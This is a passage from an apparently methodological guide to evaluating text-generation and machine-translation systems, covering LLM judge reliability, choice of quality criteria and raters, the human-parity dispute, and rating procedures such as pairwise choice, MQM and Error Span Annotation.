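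WMT25's published scores allow a rough version of this test. From English into Czech, GPT-4.1's translations led Command A's by 7.2 points with GPT-4.1 as the judge and by 6.0 with Command A as the judge, a difference of 1.2. Over six languages (Egyptian Arabic, Czech, Italian, Japanese, Korean and Russian), the difference ranged from −0.4 to 1.8 points. Any preference for a judge's own model family was small compared with the leads, which were between 2.6 and 9.5 points. It could still decide a comparison between two systems 1 point apart, and other judges may have a stronger preference than these two.

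This test also wouldn't detect a case where both judges overrate the same system. In Czech, human raters put Gemini 7.9 points ahead of GPT-4.1. The GPT-4.1 judge put Gemini only 1.8 points ahead, and the Command A judge put GPT-4.1 slightly ahead.

### Replacing the judge

How well a judge model handles the language can matter more than which model family it belongs to. Command A's developers did not optimise it for Icelandic, and the scores for three English–Icelandic systems show the effect.

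| System | Human raters | GPT-4.1 as judge | Command A as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| TowerPlus-9B | 57.4 | 76.3 | 67.1 |
| UvA-MT | 30.6 | 59.1 | 68.1 |
| CommandA-WMT | 29.0 | 57.4 | 68.0 |

Replacing GPT-4.1 with Command A as the judge would put UvA-MT ahead of TowerPlus-9B, although human raters put UvA-MT 27 points behind. The change helps CommandA-WMT, a version of Command A tuned for translation, but it helps UvA-MT just as much, and UvA-MT is built on a Google model. Command A's weak Icelandic is therefore a likelier explanation than a preference for its own model family.

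A newer or larger judge isn't always more accurate. Yang, Hou and Yang made 18 comparisons between neighbouring sizes or releases of their judges, on four datasets. After correcting for the number of tests, they found only two significant improvements, both between the two smallest Qwen3 models. On PandaLM, a set of 894 pairs of answers, the smallest Qwen3 model agreed with the human choice 77.9% of the time and the largest 76.9%. A different judge came first on each of the three datasets of paired answers.

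Asking a judge the same question several times helps little, because it tends to repeat its errors. On LLMBar, a majority vote over five answers from Qwen3-1.7B was right 48.2% of the time, compared with 46.3% for one answer. Panels of different judges also did worse than they would have if their errors had been independent. A judge can give stable results and still disagree with other judges, so it is worth checking stability and agreement separately, as *MÖVE* (Dalerci, Michael and colleagues, 2026) does for its benchmark of language models for the German public sector.

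### Cyclic preferences

A judge that compares outputs in pairs can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Gupta and Kumar (2026), in *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*, looked for such cycles in judgments of news summaries. They used 30 documents, each summarised by eight systems. Four judge models (GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen 2.5 72B and Mistral Small 3.1) compared every pair of summaries of each document three times on each of four criteria. Newer models have since overtaken these judges.

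Eight summaries form 56 groups of three. On coherence, between 0.8% and 4.1% of the groups were cycles, depending on the judge, compared with the 25% that random choices would produce. Between 33% and 50% of the documents had at least one cycle, and on fluency this rose to 67% for one judge. These document percentages are less alarming than they seem, because one cycle among 56 groups is enough to count a document. For Llama, the worst document had two cycles. Mistral's problem was more serious, since 30% of the groups on its worst document were cycles.

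Cycles cannot occur when a study compares only two systems. They matter when a study compares A and B indirectly, for example by having a judge compare each with the same older system. A can then beat the older system by more than B does and still lose to B in a direct comparison.

Removing the cycles did not make the judges' rankings of the systems more accurate overall, and the choice of judge mattered much more. On coherence, the ranking by share of wins agreed with the human ranking on 24 of the 28 system pairs with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, but on only 15 with Mistral. Removing the cycles left Mistral's figure unchanged and slightly lowered GPT-4o-mini's.

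Gupta and Kumar also tested single scores from 1 to 5. For each judge score, they worked out a range wide enough to include the human score at least 90% of the time. The range covered about three of the five possible scores for relevance and nearly all five for fluency, so the judge's fluency score was almost no help in predicting the human one. They point out that nearly all the summaries were fluent, which leaves few differences in fluency for a judge to detect.

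### Where judge models have done well

In other studies, the judges' rankings of systems held up. *MiroEval* (MiroMind Team, 2026) evaluated 13 systems that search the web and write research reports. OpenAI models judged the quality of the reports, the accuracy of their claims and the research process behind them. A human ranking agreed with the automatic one at a Kendall's τ of 0.91, which means that the two ordered about 95% of system pairs the same way if there were no ties. Tests with different judges and prompts also supported the ranking, which was stable across tasks based on users' requests and tasks generated by a program.

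MiroMind built the top-ranked system, MiroThinker-H1, so an outside replication would be valuable. Judge bias towards models from the same family is unlikely to explain the result, because it would have helped OpenAI's system, which came second. Scores on the text-only tasks ranged from 60.2 to 77.5, and a ranking of systems so far apart can be stable even if the judge makes many small errors. But the top two scored 77.5 and 76.7, and good agreement over the whole list is weak evidence of which of those two is better.

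Song, Efimov-Zhang and Gardent (2026), in *Cross-Domain, Multi-Task Data-to-Text Generation without In-Domain Training Data*, tested GPT-5.1 as a judge of texts that describe weather data, hockey games, phones and other structured data. GPT-5.1 marked the factual errors in each text, and three people checked 240 texts, which were four systems' outputs for the same 60 inputs. The judge's error counts and the human ones had a system-level correlation above 0.90. Results from a second judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, agreed closely with GPT-5.1's on how much of the input each system covered.

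Some differences between systems were very large: by GPT-5.1's count, a small fine-tuned model made 16.7 errors per weather report and a large one made 1.9. When errors are this common, a judge can miss many of them and still rank the systems correctly. The three annotators agreed well on incorrect facts, with a coefficient of 0.81 where 1 is perfect, but poorly on misleading statements and on statements that the data could not confirm. Song and colleagues attribute the poor agreement to subjectivity. Rarity may also contribute, since their best small model made 1.13 incorrect statements per text but only 0.05 that the data could not confirm. With so few cases, a few disagreements can greatly lower the coefficient, and a judge's ranking of two systems could depend on a few doubtful decisions.

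A current judge model can often distinguish systems that differ clearly, but it needs more checking when the systems are close, errors are rare, or it may not handle the language well.

### Checking a particular comparison

Four checks can reveal most of the problems above before anyone relies on a lead.

1. **Swap the order.** Have the judge compare every pair of outputs both ways round. Count a win only if the verdict is the same both times, and otherwise record a tie. Report how often the verdict changed. A judge that scores each output separately doesn't need this check, but can still have a length bias.
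2. **Use an unrelated judge.** It should come from a developer that built neither system and whose models neither system is based on. Test it first on some outputs with deliberate errors in the language and task concerned, as a judge that misses those can't confirm anything.
3. **Use a metric that helped build neither system.** List every metric and judge that the developers used to filter data, reward outputs or choose among candidates, and exclude close relatives of these as well. If a system uses reranking or MBR, score it with and without that step, to see how much the step adds on the excluded metric and on the independent one. Developers of commercial systems often don't disclose what they used, in which case the next check matters more.
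4. **Have people rate a random sample from both systems.** Raters should see both systems' outputs for the same items without knowing which system wrote which. Compare their results with the judge's results on those items only.

Suppose a judge and human raters both score 200 items from 0 to 100, and a point means about the same on both scales. The judge puts A ahead by 4 points, while the raters put B ahead by 1, so the two results differ by 5 points. If the standard deviation of that difference across items is 25 points, its 95% confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 8.5, which is good evidence that the judge favours A. If the gap between the raters' scores for the two systems has a standard deviation of 20 points across items, the interval for their result runs from B ahead by 3.8 to A ahead by 1.8. The ratings show that the judge's lead for A is too large, but not which system is better.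 A larger sample could settle that, or the evaluator could use these ratings to correct the judge's scores on other items.

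## Choosing what is rated and who rates it

The result of a human evaluation can depend on which quality raters are asked to score. In *Can Large Language Models Be an Alternative to Human Evaluations?* (2023), teachers scored 200 stories by people and 200 by GPT-2, an early language model. The human stories averaged 3.89 on grammar and GPT-2's averaged 3.88, but on relevance the averages were 3.71 and 2.37, a difference that grammar scores alone would not have shown.

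### One name, many criteria

*Twenty Years of Confusion in Human Evaluation* (Howcroft, Belz and colleagues, 2020) examined 165 papers with human evaluations from the main text-generation conferences of 2000 to 2019. The papers contained 478 evaluations of single quality criteria, under 204 different names. When the researchers grouped the evaluations by what the raters had judged, they counted only 71 distinct criteria, so many of the names were synonyms.

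Using one name for several criteria is the opposite problem, and it is more dangerous when comparing systems. "Fluency" stood for 15 different criteria or combinations of criteria, including grammaticality, readability and resemblance to human writing. Readers often could not tell which one a paper meant, because papers gave no definition for 279 of the 478 evaluations and left out the question that raters saw for 311. This also makes the figure of 71 uncertain. In the last test of the method, the annotators' agreement on which criterion an evaluation measured was between 0.12 and 0.25, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

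Belz, Mille and Thomson (2025), in *Standard Quality Criteria Derived from Current NLP Evaluations*, extended this work to 933 evaluations and derived a standard set of 114 criteria, called QCET. They identify a criterion by what would make one system better than another, regardless of the details of the experiment. For example, one study timed eight people booking flights through a dialogue system, and another timed 200 people using two search algorithms. Both measured the same criterion, since a better system lets people finish a task faster. But three papers from 2020 that all reported "fluency" measured different things. One gave no real definition, one meant grammatical and well-formed text, and one meant text that was both grammatical and logical.

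QCET also sorts criteria by what a rater needs to see. A rater can judge grammar from the output alone, but needs the source to judge whether a summary is faithful to it. For some criteria, which end of the scale is better depends on the use. Simple wording is good in a text for language learners but may be bad in a novel.

A researcher can avoid much of this confusion by writing the criterion as a full sentence. *The QCET Taxonomy of Standard Quality Criterion Names and Definitions* (2025), a longer account of the same work, has 16 templates for such sentences. With one of them, the criterion becomes "A better system produces summaries with fewer factual errors relative to the input". It also helps to try the question on a few raters first and have them explain their scores. *Human Evaluation of Creative NLG Systems* (2021), a survey of work on stories, poems and similar texts, found no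 paper that had tested its set-up beforehand.

The useful criteria change as systems improve. Yang and colleagues found that researchers who evaluate dialogue systems now ask human raters about fluency much less often than in 2020, probably because nearly all current models are fluent.

### When the criterion decides the winner

Suppose a news report says that a company's profits fell by 12% because exports were weak. System A summarises it as "Profits rose 12% as exports boomed", and system B as "Profits was fall 12% because the exports weak". A's summary is more fluent, but B's is more factually correct.

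The same thing happens with real systems. *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* proposes a rating procedure called RATE. For the paper, professional translators gave separate accuracy and fluency scores to English–Russian translations from WMT's 2024 evaluation.

| System | Accuracy | Fluency | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 78.12 | 74.81 | 76.47 |
| Yandex | 73.87 | 82.82 | 78.34 |

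GPT-4 leads by 4.25 points on accuracy and trails by 8.01 on fluency. If accuracy has weight *w* and fluency has weight 1 − *w*, GPT-4's overall lead is 4.25*w* − 8.01(1 − *w*), which is positive only if *w* is above about 0.65.

When researchers ask for "overall quality" without defining it, each rater decides the weight *w*. A rater who weights the two criteria equally would put Yandex ahead by 1.9 points, while one who gives accuracy 80% of the weight would put GPT-4 ahead by 1.8. A panel split evenly between these two kinds of rater would report a tie, even though every rater on it prefers one of the systems.

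Questions that name two criteria have the same problem. Howcroft and colleagues found 50 of these, and give the example "how grammatical and readable is this text?" It is safer to ask about each criterion separately and decide how to weight them before seeing the scores.

### What crowd workers notice

Many studies recruit crowdworkers, people who do small paid tasks online. In *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold*, Clark, August and colleagues (2021) had 780 untrained crowdworkers read five passages each and say whether a person or a language model had written each one. The crowdworkers were right 57.9% of the time when the model was GPT-2, but only 49.9% of the time, no better than guessing, when it was GPT-3.

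This may be because many workers weren't reading closely, as their explanations suggest, rather than because GPT-3 wrote as well as people did. In a sample of 150 responses, 47% of the reasons concerned form, such as spelling or tone, and 25% concerned content. But GPT-3 rarely made mistakes of form and more often made false or contradictory statements. The workers also disagreed about whether spelling mistakes were a sign of a human author or a machine.

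Brief training helped only a little. Clark and colleagues tried written advice, three practice texts with the answers explained, and practice with pairs of texts. Only the three practice texts raised accuracy significantly, to 55%, and the gain wasn't significant for stories, news or recipes taken separately.

*The Perils of Using Mechanical Turk to Evaluate Open-Ended Text Generation* (Karpinska, Akoury and Iyyer, 2021) compared how crowdworkers and English teachers rated the quality of stories written by people and by a model. The teachers' ratings distinguished the two kinds of story, but the crowdworkers' ratings did not, even after strict checks on who could take part. The crowdworkers did better when they saw a human story alongside the model's. Part of their difficulty was therefore that they had no standard to judge against, which a researcher can easily supply.

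The models in both studies are long outdated. Current models make fewer obvious mistakes, so a rater who mainly looks for bad grammar will notice even fewer of the differences between two systems.

Confident wording can also mislead raters. According to *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023), assertive language makes people less likely to notice factual errors. Suppose a cautious system and a confident one each make 20 factual errors in 100 answers, and raters notice 80% of the errors in the cautious text but only 50% in the confident text. They would count 16 errors for the cautious system and 10 for the confident one, so the confident system would seem more accurate even though both made the same number of errors. Raters who check each statement against a source are less likely to be misled this way than raters who judge by impression. A researcher can test for the effect by planting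 the same error in cautious and confident versions of a text.

### When professionals do the rating

In *Experts, Errors, and Context*, Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021) tested how much the choice of raters matters when evaluating translations. They took ten sets of translations from WMT's 2020 evaluation, some by machines and some by people, and had crowdworkers and professional translators score them on the same scale from 0 to 6. Both groups could see the whole document. For English into German, each translation had three ratings from each group.

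| Translation | Crowdworkers (rank) | Professionals (rank) |
|---|---|---|
| Human B | 5.31 (1) | 5.16 (1) |
| Human P, a free paraphrase | 5.04 (5) | 4.32 (3) |
| Tohoku-AIP-NTT, the best machine system | 5.11 (3) | 3.95 (4) |
| Online-A, the weakest machine system | 4.85 (10) | 3.32 (10) |

The gap between the best and worst translations was 0.46 points for the crowdworkers and 1.84 for the professionals. The two groups also disagreed about Human P, a translation that linguists had made by rewording an existing one as much as possible. The crowdworkers ranked it below two machine systems, but the professionals ranked it above all the machine systems. Freitag and colleagues think that crowdworkers favour literal translations because these are easier to check.

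For Chinese-to-English translation, the crowdworkers ranked a machine system first and the two human translations second and seventh, while the professionals ranked both human translations above every machine system. Part of this difference may be noise, because the crowdworkers gave one rating per translation and the professionals gave three. WMT's original ratings differed even more from the professionals' ratings. WMT had ranked a system called DiDi NLP second, and the professionals ranked it ninth out of ten. But the professionals' scores for the machine systems ranged only from 3.89 to 4.03, so the system's fall in rank reflects a small difference in quality. WMT's raters had also followed a different procedure, comparing each translation with a reference without seeing the Chinese text.

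Freitag and colleagues report that ratings on the 0–6 scale cost about the same from professional translators as from crowdworkers. This removes the usual argument for using crowdworkers to rate translations, that they are cheaper, at least for languages with enough professional translators.

Raters' expertise has to match the claim being tested. A professional translator is a good judge of whether a translated contract keeps its meaning. If the claim is that teenagers will enjoy one chatbot more than another, teenagers are the right raters, and even a linguist's precise judgments could be irrelevant.

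### Do more marked errors make a better ranking?

The RATE study compared three groups of raters, who all highlighted errors in the same English–Russian translations and gave scores. WMT's raters had done the original evaluation. In-house evaluators, native Russian speakers whose English had been tested, repeated WMT's procedure with some extra examples of errors. Thirteen professional translators used the RATE procedure.

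| | WMT's raters | In-house evaluators | Professional translators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median time per translation | 34 seconds | 2.5 minutes | 6.3 minutes |
| Errors marked per translation | 0.65 | 3.34 | 4.66 |
| Share of the professionals' errors they also marked | 21% | 52% | – |

WMT's raters therefore missed about four-fifths of the errors that the professionals marked. The professionals marked 90% of the errors that WMT's raters found, but that figure is probably too high, because the calculation counts a translation as fully covered if WMT's raters marked nothing in it. For example, if 60% of the translations had no WMT marks, an overlap of 75% on the rest would produce a figure of 90%.

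Some of the extra marks also depend on who was marking. Three in-house evaluators with the same procedure and training marked the same translations, and the overlap between pairs was 59%. That is close to the 52% and 65% overlaps between the in-house group and the professionals. Many marks must be either errors that one careful reader missed or choices that one reader disliked and another accepted. RATE allows for this with its lowest severity grade, which is for faults that some translators might not consider mistakes.

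Marking seven times as many errors changed the ranking surprisingly little. By average score, the professionals and WMT's raters put 25 of the 28 pairs of translations in the same order, and all three groups agreed on the bottom three. The other three pairs were near the top, where the scores were close. The professionals put the human translation first, at 83.94 against 83.87 for a system called Dubformer, while WMT's raters put Dubformer first and the human translation third.

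A more detailed search for errors can improve a ranking by reducing noise, if the additional marks are real errors and the raters are equally strict with every system. It can make the ranking worse if professionals mark every phrase they would have worded differently, because a system whose style they dislike will lose points for many harmless choices. The number of marks isn't enough to tell these cases apart, but independent experts could do so by reviewing a sample of the disputed marks without knowing which system or rater they came from. Researchers could also test whether readers of the better-ranked translations understand the text better.

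The cause of the difference between the groups is also unclear, because the professionals had more expertise, more time and a different procedure. The in-house results suggest that the procedure was not the main cause, since that group followed almost the same procedure as WMT's raters but found five times as many errors. Most of the RATE researchers work for Yandex, whose system was among those ranked, but the new ratings hardly helped it. It ranked fifth in WMT's ratings, fourth in the in-house ratings and fifth in the professionals' ratings.

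### The human-parity dispute

In 2018, Hassan and colleagues at Microsoft claimed that their system had reached human parity, translating Chinese news into English as well as people do. They had bilingual crowdworkers score single sentences and found no statistically significant difference between the system's translations and those of professionals. Because they defined parity as the lack of such a difference, noisy ratings make it easier to reach.

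Two teams re-examined the claim that year using Microsoft's published translations. Läubli and colleagues replaced the crowdworkers with professional translators. These raters had no clear preference when they compared the accuracy of single sentences, but they preferred the human translation when they compared whole documents. A sentence that changes a person's name from the previous paragraph can look fine alone, so raters who see sentences separately can miss mistakes that machines made more often than people.

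Toral and colleagues found that about half of the Chinese source sentences had originally been written in English and translated into Chinese for the test. Translated text tends to be simpler than original writing and can be easier to translate back. Raters clearly preferred the human translations of sentences first written in Chinese, but the difference was not significant for the sentences translated from English. Professional translators also saw a larger gap between human and machine translations than other raters did.

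Freitag and colleagues sided with the critics. In their most detailed evaluation, professionals marked errors in full documents, and they usually deducted 5 points for a major error and 1 for a minor one. From Chinese into English, the two human translations lost an average of 3.43 and 3.62 points per segment, and the best machine system lost 5.03. From English into German, two ordinary human translations lost an average of 0.75 and 0.91, compared with 2.02 for the best machine. Machines came close to human quality on some German documents but fell far short on others.

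These results show that the 2018 claim was premature, but they concern systems from 2020 and earlier. In the RATE study, the professionals rated two systems from 2024, Dubformer (83.65) and Claude 3.5 (82.39), above the human translation (80.81) on accuracy. The human translation still led on fluency, with 87.08 to Dubformer's 84.08, so whether machines had reached parity depended on the criterion. At WMT25, Algharb ranked first from English into Chinese, also ahead of the human translation.

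The human standard also varies, because a reference translation is the work of particular translators with a particular deadline. Freitag and colleagues' three German reference translations lost between 0.75 and 1.41 points. Anyone claiming parity therefore also needs to specify which human translators they mean.

### Disagreement between raters

Raters sometimes disagree because one of them has made a mistake. If two of three raters call a summary correct and the third notices a wrong date, a majority vote would discard the only right answer. When a criterion has answers that can be checked against the source, it is better to settle each disagreement that way and correct the labels.

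In other cases, raters disagree without any of them being wrong. *The Iron(ic) Melting Pot* (2023), a review of how researchers evaluate generated humour, irony and sarcasm, notes that people respond differently to such language. If 60 of 100 readers find system A funnier and 40 prefer system B, it makes no sense to call the 40 inaccurate, and an average that puts A slightly ahead would hide how many people prefer B.

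The teachers' story ratings fit this distinction. Their scores for the human stories had a standard deviation of 1.40 for likability and 0.97 for grammar. Differences in taste would produce this gap, but so would stories that vary more in appeal than in grammar. Researchers need several raters for each text to tell these explanations apart.

Asking the same readers to compare the same pairs of outputs again a few weeks later can help to distinguish taste from carelessness. If nearly all choose as before, their preferences are probably real. If many switch, their first answers were partly random. Readers can also make the same mistake twice, so this test doesn't replace checking the facts.

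Raters can also agree about which texts are better but differ in strictness. In Freitag and colleagues' English–German study, the strictest professional rater deducted an average of 2.45 points per segment and the most lenient 1.69. That 0.76-point difference is larger than the gap between the best machine system and the second-worst, and would have distorted the ranking if different people had rated different systems. But each rater scored all ten translations of the same documents, so strictness affected every system about equally. Freitag and colleagues also gave raters a "neutral" label for matters of pure opinion, which deducted no points.

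What researchers should report depends on the kind of disagreement between raters. For a factual criterion, readers need to know how often raters agreed before discussion, how the researchers settled disputes and whether settling them changed the ranking of the systems. For a matter of taste, readers need to know what share of raters preferred each system, how many saw no difference and who the raters were. If the researchers planned to compare groups, such as native speakers and learners, they should report each group's results separately. If a group has few raters, an apparent difference in taste may be due to chance. Releasing the individual ratings lets others test different explanations of the disagreement.

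## Choosing the rating procedure

Suppose raters compare systems A and B on 100 items. A is better on 60 of them by 1 point on a 100-point scale, and B is better on the other 40 by 10 points. If the raters only say which output is better, A wins 60% of the items. If they score each output, B leads by 3.4 points on average. Both results are correct, because choosing the better output only measures how often a system does better, while scoring also measures by how much.

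Even machine translation has not settled on a permanent rating procedure. WMT offers metric developers its past ratings, which are rankings for 2008–2015, single scores for 2016–2022, categorised error marks for 2020–2024 and a mixture of marks and scores for 2025.

### Scoring each output

In direct rating, the rater reads an output, usually with its source, and gives it a score. A Likert scale offers a few labelled options, such as five steps from "very poor" to "very good", which researchers convert to numbers. Other studies use a slider from 0 to 100. Each output needs only one quick judgement, and the system's result is the average score. But raters have different standards. The ten professionals in *Hy-MT3*, whose scores differed widely, used a 0–100 scale.

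Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2022), in *The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation*, object to averaging ratings. An average treats the step from 1 to 2 as equal to the step from 4 to 5, but a rater may not value the outputs that way. Suppose a rater thinks one excellent story is worth many passable ones, and values a story rated 1 at 0 units, a 3 at 10, a 4 at 20 and a 5 at 100. Half of system A's stories get a 5 and half get a 1. Half of system B's get a 4 and half get a 3. B has the higher average rating, 3.5 to 3.0, but A's stories are worth an average of 50 units to this rater and B's only 15.

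Ethayarajh and Jurafsky prove that Likert ratings can reverse a rater's true preference in this way. For open-ended tasks such as story writing, they propose asking raters for the probability that one system is better than another. This method recovered the order of GPT-3 models by size, while averaged ratings recovered fewer than half of the expected differences. The comparison relies on larger GPT-3 models writing better stories, which is plausible, but model size isn't an independent measure of quality.

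A 0–100 scale lets a rater score excellent outputs far above good ones, but doesn't require it. Averaging the scores of several raters adds the assumption that a point means the same to each of them. Researchers can at least publish how many of each system's outputs received each score. Readers who care mainly about avoiding very bad outputs, or about getting a few excellent ones, can then see which system suits them.

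### Choosing between outputs

In pairwise choice, the rater sees two outputs for the same item, in random order, and picks the better one. Many people find this easier than giving a number, and a strict rater and a lenient one can make the same choice. Allowing "no difference" as an answer is sensible, because raters who have no preference but must choose will pick at random, which pulls both systems' win rates towards 50%.

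With two systems, the result is the share of items that each one wins. With more, researchers often fit a Bradley-Terry model, which gives each system *i* a strength *s*ᵢ such that

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(sᵢ − sⱼ)))

A program finds the strengths that make the raters' choices most probable. Suppose A beats C on 75 of 100 items and B beats C on 60. If C's strength is 0, A's is ln(75/25) = 1.10 and B's is ln(60/40) = 0.41. The model then predicts that A would beat B on about 67% of items, although no rater has compared them. This saves work because raters don't have to compare every pair, and ten systems form 45 pairs. But the model assumes that one number can describe each system's strength, so the prediction can be wrong if raters prefer A to C and B to C for different reasons.

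Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues (2026) also point out in *Contrastive ESA* that raw results aren't comparable when systems have been compared with different opponents, since a system compared only with the best will have lost more often. A model such as Bradley-Terry corrects for this, but the strengths it estimates are harder to interpret than an average score. They also don't measure absolute quality, so a system that beats all the others can still be too poor to use.

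Best-worst scaling gets more comparisons from each reading. The rater sees several outputs, often four, and picks the best and the worst. If A is best and D is worst, these two choices settle five of the six pairs, leaving only B against C. A common score is

(times chosen as best − times chosen as worst) / times shown

so a system that appeared 40 times and was best 18 times and worst 6 times gets 0.30. The score runs from −1 to 1 and depends on the other outputs in each set, so every system should meet a similar mix. The rater also has to keep four texts in mind, which is harder with documents than with sentences. With only two systems, best-worst scaling is the same as pairwise choice.

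### Marking errors

Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM) bases a translation's score on its errors instead of a rater's overall impression. A professional translator highlights each error and labels its category, such as mistranslation or grammar, and its severity. The researcher then converts these labels into a score using fixed weights. Freitag and colleagues deducted the usual 5 points for a major error and 1 for a minor one, but also 0.1 for a minor punctuation error and 25 for text too garbled to count as a translation.

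The weights given to major and minor errors can decide which system wins. Suppose system A makes 0.4 major and 1.0 minor errors per item, and system B makes 0.2 major and 2.5 minor ones. With the usual weights of 5 points for a major error and 1 for a minor one, A loses 3.0 points per item and B loses 3.5, so A wins. If a major error counts for 10 points, A loses 5.0 and B loses 4.5, so B wins. The two systems tie when a major error counts for 7.5 points. For drug labels, a weight above 5 may well be right. The error marks don't depend on the weights, so a researcher can recalculate the result under different weights without new ratings.

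Error Span Annotation (ESA), which Kocmi and colleagues introduced in 2024, is a cheaper mixture of error marking and direct rating. The rater does the following:

1. Reads the source and the translation in their document.
2. Highlights each error and marks it as minor or major, without naming a category.
3. Marks any omission with a special tag.
4. Gives the translation a score from 0 to 100.

The guidelines describe 0 as broken, 33 as flawed, 66 as good with small issues and 100 as perfect. Marking the errors first makes the rater read closely, but no formula connects the marks to the score. Raters can therefore treat one disastrous mistake differently from one serious mistake, but their scores can also contradict their marks. In WMT25's Serbian ratings, translations with every word marked as wrong got widely varying scores.

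| Procedure | What it yields | Main cost or weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Likert or 0–100 rating | An average score for each system | Raters use the scale differently |
| Pairwise choice | Share of wins, or Bradley-Terry strengths | No size of difference on an item; many pairs if there are many systems |
| Best-worst scaling | A relative score for each system | Several texts to read at once; no absolute quality |
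| MQM | Errors by type and severity, and a weighted score | Expert time; the weights are a choice |
| ESA | Marked errors and a 0–100 score | Marks and scores can disagree |

Pairwise choice is usually enough to learn which of two systems people prefer. For translation, ESA is better if the decision depends on the size of the difference, as when one system costs more. MQM is worth the effort when someone will use its error categories, for example to find out whether a new system makes fewer mistranslations or just has better grammar.

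Evaluators also have to decide how much of the document to show. In *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026), people used ESA to rate ten systems segment by segment and in whole documents. Showing whole documents did not produce a different ranking, although it divided the systems into six groups instead of four. This seems to conflict with the human-parity dispute, in which showing whole documents revealed a preference for the human translation. This may be because segments in recent WMT data are a paragraph or longer and already provide some context, while the raters in 2018 saw single sentences.

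### Which rater scores which output

A good rating procedure can still rank systems in the wrong order if the outputs are badly divided among the raters. Suppose system A's true average score is 70 and system B's is 74. A lenient rater adds 10 points to every score, and a strict rater subtracts 10. If the lenient rater scores 80% of A's outputs and 20% of B's, and the strict rater scores the rest, A's expected average is 76 and B's is 68.

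| | Lenient rater's average | Strict rater's average | Raw average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (true average 70) | 80, for 80% of items | 60, for 20% of items | 76 |
| B (true average 74) | 84, for 20% of items | 64, for 80% of items | 68 |

A now leads by 8 points although B is better by 4. Rating more items won't remove this error if the division of work stays the same, because the error is a bias.

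Having the same rater score both systems' outputs for each item removes this bias. The lenient rater then gives A 80 and B 84, the strict one gives them 60 and 64, and B leads by 4 points with either rater. Assigning raters to outputs at random also removes the bias but leaves noise, which with 100 items and these two raters would add a standard error of about 1.4 points to the difference between the systems.

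Having the same raters judge every system doesn't help if a rater is strict with only one of them. Someone who dislikes free translations will mark down the system that produces them, however fairly the researcher divides the work. This is a reason to use several raters and look at each one's results separately.

Researchers can also try to correct for strictness afterwards by standardising each rater's scores:

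z = (score − the rater's average) / the rater's standard deviation

This works well if every rater scored a similar mix of outputs, but in the example they did not. If the two systems have equally many outputs, the lenient rater's average is 80.8 and the strict one's is 63.2. Subtracting these averages puts B ahead again, but by only 2.6 points instead of its real lead of 4. The lead shrinks because the strict rater saw most of B's better outputs, which raised that rater's average. If the lenient rater had scored only A and the strict one only B, both systems would average zero, even though B is better.

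Dividing by each rater's standard deviation can cause a similar problem. A rater whose batch contained only good translations may have a standard deviation of 3 points, while a rater with a mixed batch may have one of 15. After standardising, a 3-point difference in the first batch counts as much as a 15-point difference in the second.

A safer correction is a regression that estimates an effect for each rater and each system together. In the example it would recover the full 4 points, because both raters scored some outputs from both systems. If each rater had scored only one system, no calculation could separate the rater's strictness from the system's quality.

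*Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (Riley, Deutsch and colleagues, 2024) tested choices of rating procedure on nearly 140,000 MQM annotations by professional translators in two language pairs. The researchers simulated repeated studies and checked how often the system rankings agreed. Rankings were more stable when one rater scored all the systems' translations of a document. On a fixed budget, it was better to rate more items once each than fewer items several times. The paper also recommends giving raters equal amounts of work and normalising their scores.

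One rating per item doesn't show how much raters disagree. A researcher who needs to know that can have a second person rate a small part of the sample.

### Several outputs on one screen

A rater who scores all of a document's translations may still see them one at a time and forget how strictly they judged the first. Contrastive ESA, developed by Zouhar and colleagues, shows several translations next to the source. The rater reads the source once, and noticing an error in one translation can help them spot the same error in another. Each translation still gets its own error marks and score, so the researcher can rank systems by their average scores without fitting a model.

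The new guidelines also set scores in steps of 5 and describe each range more fully. A score of 85–100, for example, means that the translation conveys the complete meaning, reads naturally and needs little or no proofreading. A translation in the wrong language gets 0. Raters complete a tutorial first and can go back to change earlier scores.

Zouhar and colleagues first tested these changes on their own, with one translation per screen. They compared the old and new versions of ESA on three machine systems and a human translation. Two raters' scores for the same translation differed by 15.9 points on average with the old version and 13.4 with the new one. With the new version, raters also marked more errors per item (3.5, up from 2.8) and took longer (167 seconds, up from 151). Clearer instructions thus reduced disagreement even when raters saw only one translation at a time. The ranking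 was no more stable, at 0.962 with the new version and 0.964 with the old.

The main experiment used English–Japanese translations from WMT25, with 97 segments in 38 documents. Professional translators rated nine machine systems and a human translation, with one to four outputs on each screen. Two of the translations appeared twice, which showed how consistent each rater was. Two sets of raters did all the work, and no rater saw the same document with different numbers of outputs.

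| Outputs per screen | Seconds per item | Difference between two raters | Difference between one rater's two scores | Ranking stability | Errors marked per item |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 77.8 | 20.0 | 9.7 | 0.802 | 1.9 |
| 2 | 55.4 | 19.0 | 14.1 | 0.786 | 1.3 |
| 3 | 53.7 | 17.0 | 10.5 | 0.813 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 59.3 | 19.0 | 8.4 | 0.797 | 1.6 |

Zouhar and colleagues recommend showing raters three outputs at once. This cut the time per item by 31% and the disagreement between raters by 3 points. The recommendation also fits the raters' own views. When asked how many outputs they could handle at once, they answered 2, 2, 3, 3, 3 and 4.

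The saving in time is the clearest result, but it varied with the material. With three outputs, news took 43 seconds per item instead of 81 and speech took 71 instead of 100, but social media posts took 56 instead of 55. The raters also marked fewer errors when they saw three outputs, 1.5 per item instead of 1.9. At the one-output rate of 40.5 seconds per error, that difference alone would account for about 16 of the 24 seconds saved. The unmarked errors may have been trivial ones that looked unimportant next to worse translations, or real ones that the raters missed.

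The drop in disagreement calls for similar caution. Disagreement fell by 15%, but the gap between the best and worst systems' averages also shrank by about 17%, from 22.4 points to 18.7. Lower disagreement makes systems easier to tell apart only if it falls by a larger proportion than the differences between them. This may be why the ranking became hardly any more stable.

Zouhar and colleagues measured stability by repeatedly ranking the systems on part of the ratings and using Kendall's τ to compare each result with the ranking on all the ratings. The rise in τ from 0.802 to 0.813 means that about 90.7% of system pairs kept their order, up from 90.1%. Stability was slightly lower with two or four outputs than with one. The measure compares each version of the procedure only with itself, so a version with a constant bias could score very well.

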